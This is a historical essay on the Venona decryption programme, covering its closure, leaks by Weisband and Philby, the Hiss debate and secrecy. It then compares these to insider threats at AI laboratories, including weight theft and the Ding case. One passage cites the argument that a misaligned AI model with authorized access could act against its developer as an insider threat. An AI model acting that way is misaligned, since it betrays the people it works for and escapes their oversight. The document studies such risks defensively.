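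GCHQ considered closing or reducing its operation in 1959, and NSA considered cutting back in the early 1960s. Both carried on, mainly because the security services that used the translations still had leads to follow and hoped to identify more agents. In 1977 William Crowell, who headed the NSA division that housed the remaining analysts, decided that the programme should end in about two years. NSA later set the end date at 1 October 1980.

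The group issued 39 new translations in its last two years and revised eight others. In January 1980 Bill Kulp, one of the unit's last heads, recommended keeping to the closing date because the material was very old, investigators had trouble finding other evidence to support it, and the analysts had exhausted the most important messages. Mildred Hayes, Angeline Nanni and Janice Cram kept looking for solutions until the end. The final total was about 3,000 translations, fewer than half of which had existed in 1958.

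### Who knew, and when

Moscow learned about the work well before most of the American government did.

| Date | Who | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1944 | Moscow | Probably a vague warning that originated with Lauchlin Currie |
| August 1944 | Moscow | From Philby, that about fifteen people at Bletchley Park were working on Soviet ciphers |
| Late summer 1947 | FBI | That the Army had begun to read Soviet espionage messages |
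| From February 1948 | Moscow | Weisband's reports on Arlington Hall |
| October 1948 | A few CIA officers | Some of Gardner's early reports |
| 1949 to 1951 | Moscow | Philby's reports, based on the translations |
| August 1952 | CIA | A formal briefing, followed by translations in 1953 |
| July 1995 | The public | The first 49 translations |

CIA officers saw some of Gardner's reports in 1948 because they shared a counter-intelligence centre with the Army and Navy. When the centre asked for more early in 1949, Carter Clarke apparently told his staff not to provide any. Arlington Hall also refused CIA requests for messages about Soviet agents in the OSS, the CIA's wartime predecessor. The OSS had a terrible reputation for security, so the refusal was cautious, but it kept the evidence from the agency that probably needed it most. The CIA finally joined the work after William Harvey, one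 of its counter-intelligence officers, received a briefing on 18 August 1952, more than a year after Philby had left Washington.

It is not clear whether anyone told President Truman about Venona. Haynes and Klehr (1999), in *Venona*, a history of Soviet espionage in the United States, write that General Omar Bradley, the Army's chief of staff, apparently decided against telling him because the White House tended to leak. The FBI, the Justice Department and the CIA gave Truman much of the substance in reports that did not reveal it came from Soviet cables. He distrusted J. Edgar Hoover and suspected that the reports were exaggerated for political reasons, so he might have taken them more seriously had he known the source.

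Benson and Warner found no definitive evidence that Truman was briefed on Venona. They point out that he kept dismissing the charges against officials who appear in the cables, and that in 1956 he wrote that the country had been almost free of espionage during the war. This suggests to them that he either never heard about Venona or did not grasp its significance. But his public statements are weak evidence, since he would have had to protect the secret if he knew it, and he had political reasons to play down the spying. According to an FBI memorandum from October 1949, Bradley said he would take responsibility for telling the President if the contents ever required it, but no known record shows that he did.

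The public had a few clues before 1995. In July 1948 newspapers reported Bentley's story that a White House aide had heard the Americans were about to break "the Russian secret code", but almost nothing more came out for some thirty years. Journalists and retired officers then began to publish partial accounts. In 1986 Lamphere described his work with Gardner but was not allowed to use the name Venona, and a year later the former MI5 officer Peter Wright described the programme in *Spycatcher*. Benson first proposed writing a history in about 1981, but the head of the NSA office that had run the programme thought the subject too sensitive.

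In July 1995 the director of the CIA released 49 translations about atomic espionage. Four larger releases came out by the autumn of 1996, and a sixth release later added 24 messages and restored some names that NSA had removed for privacy.

### What the secrecy protected

Haynes and Klehr argue that the secrecy seriously damaged American politics. The public had to judge the spy cases from defectors' testimony and a mass of circumstantial evidence, while the government withheld the KGB's own telegrams. Senator Joseph McCarthy could mix accurate charges against some officials with false ones against Dean Acheson and George Marshall, and few people could tell them apart. Others saw McCarthy's excesses and rejected the charges altogether. By the 1980s, the two historians write, many commentators thought Soviet espionage had been minor.

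They also think that publication might have saved the Rosenbergs' lives. At the trial, Greenglass was the only atomic spy in the United States the public knew about, so Julius Rosenberg, who had recruited him, took most of the blame. The cables pointed to three other sources in the bomb project, all probably more valuable than Greenglass. A judge who knew this might have sentenced Julius to prison. Ethel's part would also have looked smaller. This is plausible, but it assumes that the government would have published the cables by early 1951, during the Korean War and while still searching for HOMER.

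The secrecy also did harm within the government. Benson and Warner write that many intelligence officers without access to Venona thought the spy cases of the 1940s were McCarthyite hysteria, and that this probably led some of them to underestimate Soviet espionage. They still call the secrecy "not illogical", given the danger of war with the Soviet Union.

Talbot de Malahide, a Foreign Office official, argued for secrecy in a minute of 28 September 1953. Tony Percy, who runs the website Coldspur, quotes it in *Inkblots and Bullet Holes*. Malahide accepted that the Russians could not prevent further decryption, but argued that if they knew the British were still doing it, they could take defensive action and probably ruin any chance of using the results. Percy replies that Moscow already knew about the work from Weisband and Philby and had no reason to wait for an announcement. He thinks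 the real motive was embarrassment at how badly Soviet agents had penetrated British institutions.

Percy is largely right about the messages the codebreakers had read by early 1951. Philby had regularly received translations, and once he came under suspicion, the British and the Americans had to assume that Moscow knew what he knew. They could have published some of those translations without telling the KGB much new.

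But Malahide was thinking about future results. No Soviet source is known to have reported on the GRU break of 1952, the older KGB codebook, the naval messages or the Swedish intercepts. Soviet agents did serious damage to NSA around 1960, but nobody has shown that they reported on Venona. Even without a source, the KGB could have listed every message that used a duplicated page if it had kept good records, since it had printed the pads and sent the telegrams, but it would not have known which of those messages the Americans had copies of.

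Philby's early reports to the KGB were also muddled. In a message that Percy dates to March 1950, Philby said the codebreakers had a machine that did in a day what would take a thousand people a thousand years. He correctly reported that a one-time pad had been used twice, but he overstated how much a half-burnt codebook had helped them. He also expected them to succeed within six to twelve months, although they had already been reading KGB messages for more than three years.

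Secrecy about which messages the codebreakers could read was therefore reasonable in 1953 and for some years afterwards. Hiding the whole programme until 1995 is harder to justify, because by then it had been closed for fifteen years and most of the messages were fifty years old.

### ALES and Alger Hiss

Publication did not settle every case, including that of Alger Hiss, a State Department official who attended the Yalta conference in February 1945. Whittaker Chambers, a former GRU courier, accused Hiss in 1948, and a jury convicted him of perjury in January 1950. Hiss maintained his innocence until he died in 1996.

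The case that he appears in Venona rests on a single telegram, which the KGB's Washington office sent on 30 March 1945. It reported a conversation with an agent called ALES, who had worked for the GRU continuously since 1935 and led a small group, mostly his relatives, that supplied only military information. After the Yalta conference, ALES had gone on to Moscow, where a senior Soviet official had passed on the GRU's thanks.

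Hiss fits much of this. He was one of very few State Department officials who travelled from Yalta to Moscow, and Chambers had described him as working for the GRU in the mid-1930s. The FBI had decided by June 1950 that he was ALES, although Lamphere's study that month was more tentative. NSA's published verdict is that ALES was "probably" Hiss. The internal history seems to make the identification more firmly, since the title of its chapter on Hiss gives ALES as his cover name without qualification.

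John Lowenthal, a lawyer and friend of Hiss, argued in 2000 that the description did not fit. Chambers had accused Hiss of passing on State Department papers in the 1930s, whereas ALES dealt in military information and was still active in 1945. Lowenthal also read the Russian text differently and thought the person who had gone to Moscow was the Soviet official. In 2007 Kai Bird and Svetlana Chervonnaya proposed another member of the American delegation, Wilder Foote. They relied on a KGB message of 5 March 1945, which placed ALES in Mexico City when Hiss was already back in Washington.

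That message is known from Alexander Vassiliev's notes on KGB files, but the same notes contain other documents that call Hiss an agent by his real name. Those documents have persuaded most historians of Soviet espionage that he was one, and that ALES was probably Hiss. The KGB officer who placed ALES in Mexico City could have been relying on information a few days old. If the telegram of 30 March were the only evidence, historians could say little more than that ALES was probably Hiss. Benson's history warns that a name in the traffic is not certain proof that the person worked for the Russians.

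### What the records show about Weisband and Philby

The cables are good evidence that Philby was STANLEY and fairly good evidence that Weisband was ZVENO. They contain almost nothing about how either man betrayed Venona, because nearly all the readable messages predate the betrayals. Weisband began supplying documents in 1948 and Philby reached Washington in 1949, long after the KGB's main offices had run out of duplicated pages.

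Canberra is a partial exception, since analysts could read some of its messages until June 1948. On 2 June the head of the KGB's cipher section urgently asked Canberra to confirm that it had received "code 0177-B", which Moscow had sent on 8 January. Percy takes the code to mean new pads. If he is right, Moscow sent the replacements a few weeks before Weisband started delivering documents, so Weisband's reports cannot have been the reason for sending them. The reports might have prompted the June reminder. But Canberra kept using duplicated pages for months after Weisband resumed contact, which suggests that Moscow was slow to understand the danger.

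NSA published only the last and best translation of each message, sometimes after decades of revision. A historian who wants to know what Philby could have read in 1950 needs the earlier versions, or the reports that GCHQ circulated at the time.

The best evidence of what the two men told Moscow comes from KGB files. Vassiliev read some of them in the mid-1990s under an arrangement that involved payment to the Russian side. He was researching *The Haunted Wood*, which he wrote with the American historian Allen Weinstein. His notes give the dates of Weisband's contacts and the KGB's opinion of Weisband's material, which no American source could supply. But he copied from files that Russian officials chose to show him, and outsiders cannot compare his notes with the originals. The notes also do not list the ciphers that Weisband compromised.

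The evidence on Philby has similar limits. John Costello, a British writer who saw Guy Burgess's KGB file, told Benson that by late September 1949 Philby knew that the British and the Americans believed CHARLES was Klaus Fuchs. Benson and Warner cite various accounts that Moscow began warning Fuchs's American contacts in October that they might have to flee. If so, Philby's information may have helped the couriers, even though nobody seems to have warned Fuchs. But the evidence that Philby knew about Fuchs by then depends on Costello's summary of his own notes.

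Officers' memoirs are useful for personal impressions but much less reliable on ciphers and dates. Lamphere wrote under NSA restrictions, confused codebooks with ciphers, and had no first-hand knowledge of Weisband. The KGB general Pavel Sudoplatov wrote in 1994 that American codebreakers had not played the decisive role in exposing Soviet spies, since the KGB had replaced the codebook captured at Petsamo. He did not realize, or would not admit, that the Americans had solved the replacement too. If he did not know, Weisband's and Philby's reports may have reached only a small circle in Moscow.

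The internal history by Benson and Phillips is the best source on who had access to what at Arlington Hall. Phillips had worked there, which gave him detailed knowledge of the work but also a personal stake in the codebreakers' reputation. The most damaging redactions are in the discussion of the Soviet systems that Weisband may have compromised. Without the redacted names and dates, nobody outside the agencies can compare when he had access to a system with when the codebreakers lost it.

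Percy goes further and accuses the CIA and NSA of behaving "dishonorably and deceptively" in their histories. He thinks they exaggerated the skill of the American analysts and hid the help the analysts got from captured codebooks, stolen texts and the British. He also believes writers have overstated the harm Currie, Weisband and Philby did to Venona, since most of the damage Weisband caused was to work on other Soviet systems.

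His best point concerns the stolen texts. Lamphere and a separate official history of NSA both mention that FBI agents photographed Soviet papers in New York in 1944. According to the official history, the papers came from a burglary at Amtorg and included unenciphered messages and their enciphered versions, but Gardner did not receive them until 1948. Phillips wrote that the breakthrough of 1943 to 1946 owed nothing to plain-text copies. That could be literally true, but it leaves out material that would have helped a great deal soon afterwards.

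Percy is less convincing on codebooks. He finds it incredible that the Americans had a copy of the Petsamo book from 1945 and did not use it until 1953. Gardner and Howse recognized it as a probable KGB book in 1949, but they could not use it until somebody could strip the key from the older messages. Percy also suspects that Gardner's book with the supposed bullet hole came from John Tiltman. A British record describes a Red Army codebook with a bullet mark that the Finns gave Tiltman in 1940, so the story may be based on more than an ink blot. But Percy has not shown that this book reached Gardner, and the internal history openly describes how Gardner used a captured book as a model.

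Percy's complaint about the state of the archive is easier to verify. When he examined NSA's website in late 2025, it listed about 1,500 documents alphabetically and stopped at "Moscow", leaving out roughly half the translations. The search function did not work. Britain's National Archives had not digitized GCHQ's collection.

Percy would like somebody to attack the unsolved passages again with modern computers and artificial intelligence. NSA marked a passage "unrecovered" if the analysts had too little text to solve it, and "unrecoverable" if the Soviets had used the key only once. More computing power might fill some of the unrecovered gaps or find matches that the analysts missed, but the rest will stay unreadable. Any new attempt would also need the original digits, and he does not know whether NSA or GCHQ still has them in readable form.

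## The case as a comparison for security at AI laboratories

A secret technical lead can end in three ways. A rival may develop the same thing independently. GCHQ's mathematicians invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but American academics published the same ideas within a few years. An insider may give the secret to a rival, as Klaus Fuchs did with the design of the atomic bomb. If the lead depends on a rival's mistake, an insider may warn the rival, as Weisband and Philby did.

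Copying a secret does a different kind of harm from warning a target that its messages are being read. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, which ended the American monopoly, but the United States could still build and use its own bombs. Weisband's reports gave Moscow no new ability to read American messages. They very likely helped cause the cipher losses of 1948, which destroyed an American ability to read Soviet messages without passing that ability to anyone else.

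### What an AI laboratory could lose

People who write about security at AI companies worry mostly about copying, especially of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organization RAND, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas somebody who already had the weights could produce about 750 words for an estimated half a cent or less. The owner could still use the model after the theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such theft to atomic espionage in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, asking readers to imagine Nazi Germany with a duplicate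 of every bomb made at Los Alamos.

A thief could also take research methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's successor to the 2024 report, gives the example of training a model on human feedback. A rival that had learned this technique before its publication could have improved every model it trained from then on, though it would still have needed computers, data and good engineers. Stolen weights are a finished model and useful immediately, while a stolen method can stay useful for several generations of models. In both cases the original owner keeps the capability but no longer has it exclusively.

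Disclosing an unpatched software flaw would be more like the loss of a cipher. Suppose an intelligence service finds a flaw in the software that a foreign ministry uses. It can read the ministry's files until somebody else finds and fixes the flaw. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND study, which found that an average of 6.9 years passed between an exploit developer discovering such a flaw and somebody else publicly disclosing it. An insider could end the access much sooner by telling the ministry.

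The warning might still take time to work, because software users can be as slow to act as the KGB was with its duplicated pads in Canberra. RAND reported in 2024 that 11 per cent of Java codebases were still vulnerable to Log4Shell, a flaw made public in 2021.

AI makes this kind of loss more relevant because models are getting better at finding flaws. OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But an insider who gave away a list of flaws would not destroy the model that had found them, and its owner could use it to look for more. Arlington Hall also kept its analysts in 1948, although they could not break the new Soviet ciphers.

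Another difference is that a company that finds a flaw in somebody's software usually wants the maker to fix it. Warning the maker can harm only those who intend to exploit the flaw. The comparison with the 1948 losses therefore applies mainly to intelligence services that use AI and to laboratories that work for them. For most of what an AI laboratory keeps secret, Fuchs is a better comparison than Weisband.

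### Models that the public cannot use

Laboratories do not always release their strongest models. Axios reported in August that Anthropic was heavily using a model called "Model 2" internally for coding, data generation and other work, and had no plans to release it. The company noted a clear improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than its Mythos model had brought earlier in the year.

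Keeping a model internal prevents rivals from copying it by asking it millions of questions and training another model to imitate its answers. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, told AI Frontiers for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that nobody could connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that outsiders could not extract sensitive information from it. To copy an unreleased model, a foreign service would have to hack the company or one of its suppliers, or recruit somebody with access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes internal models as high-value targets for theft and warns that they also increase the harm a malicious employee could do.

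### What writers on AI security say about insiders

Writers on AI security rarely mention Venona. In its discussion of human intelligence, RAND's 2024 report names Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside American intelligence, Robert Hanssen, who sold FBI secrets to Moscow, and Philby, whom it wrongly places in MI5. It does not discuss Weisband there, although he fits its category of "candidate placement" at least as well as Philby does. In candidate placement, a foreign service recruits and trains people before they join the organization. RAND points out that the service may have trained them long before it chose that organization as a target. Weisband was a KGB agent years before Arlington Hall began work on the Soviet cables.

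RAND used interviews with 32 experts to estimate how often different attacks would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. It estimated that bribing or persuading an employee would work 60 to 80 per cent of the time in a standard operation by a leading state, and more than 80 per cent of the time in a top-priority one. Getting a candidate hired would work 40 to 60 per cent of the time in a standard operation, and also more than 80 per cent in a top-priority one. Success here means only that the attack brings the thief closer to the model's weights.

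These figures are informed guesses. Only two of the experts specialized in insider threats, and opinions on human intelligence varied widely. But the experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

The 2026 report is more relevant to what happened at Arlington Hall, because a research method, unlike a huge file of weights, can leak when somebody explains it in a short conversation or reads it off a screen. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. The report also adds to RAND's list of attacks "shoulder surfing", or looking at other people's screens and papers, much as Weisband did at Gardner's desk in 1946. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, friendly hackers obtained sensitive information this way in 91 per cent of their attempts.

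The report's main remedy is compartmentation, which should apply to people and computer systems as well as documents. This is sensible, since Arlington Hall had restricted conversation but not movement. Compartmentation also slows research by limiting how freely researchers can talk. At the two highest of the report's five security levels, a laboratory might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communications, and might need government help.

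AI tools can undermine these barriers. An AI coding assistant may have access to a company's whole codebase, and its suggestions may reveal parts of the code to employees who aren't allowed to see them. Weisband had similarly broad access because his job was to help colleagues. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that organizations should treat AI models themselves as possible insider threats, because a model with authorized access could act against its developer's intentions.

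Better vetting is another common proposal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that the commercial background checks most technology companies use are insufficient, and suggests expanding government clearances or something like them. Stricter checks might exclude some people with obvious foreign ties or money problems. But Weisband passed the Army's checks, so a clearance should not be a reason to give somebody wide access.

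The wartime atomic project also shows the limits of vetting. AI Frontiers illustrates what a secret government AI project might require by describing the isolation of Los Alamos and the FBI's background checks on a workforce that peaked at nearly 129,000. It does not mention that Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass spied at Los Alamos.

The article's more useful precedent is the NSA's response to Edward Snowden's leak of its documents in 2013. The agency began requiring two authorized people to approve high-risk actions and monitoring its staff for unusual behaviour. A laboratory could protect its weights with similar rules without isolating all its staff. Nevo said that most of the work would not require direct access to a leading model's full weights, so the strictest measures would affect only small groups. RAND's 2024 report also recommends software that lets employees use a model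 without letting them copy it. Methods are harder to protect this way because researchers have to understand them to improve them.

### Insider cases at AI companies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed public cases of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had counted one or arguably two irreversible leaks of leading models by 2024, involving Meta and the French company Mistral. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and says there are probably many more cases that the public does not know about. The lack of confirmed weight thefts is only mildly reassuring, because direct evidence of a theft can take a long time to come out. In Weisband's case, direct evidence of what he gave the KGB took more than forty years.

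The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a former software engineer at Google. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarizes the evidence from his trial. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about Google's AI technology to a personal cloud account. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer and resigned less than two weeks later.

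The authorities arrested Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. On 20 August the judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft conviction, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge found that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and that the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government.

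On 19 October the US State Department announced sanctions on Ding's company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, which invests in Chinese start-ups. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding was by then appealing his remaining conviction. Ding copied what he took, so Google could still use all of it.

An insider can also damage the owner's work directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions a Chinese press report that an intern sabotaged a model's training by altering code, but acknowledges that little is known about the incident. If the account is true, the sabotage does not fit any of the three ways of losing a lead, because the intern neither helped a rival nor warned a target.

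### How far the comparison goes

Weisband and Philby show that insiders can betray even a closely held secret, but two agents in one programme are not enough to estimate how likely betrayal is at a laboratory. Historians know so much about the two men partly because they were caught or exposed, and nobody has counted all the comparable programmes that had no spies.

Ultra, the intelligence from breaking German ciphers, is a counterexample. About 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park and its outstations by the end of the war, yet Germany never discovered how much of its traffic the British were reading and kept using its Enigma cipher machine. Most of the British public first heard about Ultra in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, a retired officer who had helped distribute the intelligence, published *The Ultra Secret*.

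But Bletchley Park did have a Soviet agent, John Cairncross, who belonged to the same Cambridge group as Philby. He worked there in 1942 and 1943 and gave decrypted German messages to the KGB. The Soviet Union was fighting Germany and had no reason to warn it, so Ultra survived partly because the known spy worked for Germany's enemy. Ultra shows that thousands of people can keep a secret from an enemy that has no agents among them. An AI laboratory may find secrecy harder, because several foreign services and many commercial rivals would like a copy of its work.

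Ding's apparent motives also differed greatly from Philby's. Philby served the Soviet Union out of conviction and could be most useful by staying quietly in his job. Ding wanted to start a business, so he had to tell investors what he could build. A commercial thief may therefore be easier to catch, and usually has no reason to warn the target of an intelligence operation.

But the two kinds of motive can overlap. Weisband talked about "our people" in Russia but also took the KGB's money. RAND points out that recruiters can lie about whom they work for and what they want. For example, an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might agree to help somebody who claims to be trying to slow it down.

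Finally, rivals may catch up without spies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some innovations give a company an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain valuable for years. They cite an estimate that about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. At that pace, stealing a method that halves the computing needed would save a rival about eight months, and stealing one that cuts it to a quarter would save about sixteen. The savings would be smaller if progress has sped up since 2023. Weisband's reports may likewise have mainly affected when the 1948 losses happened.
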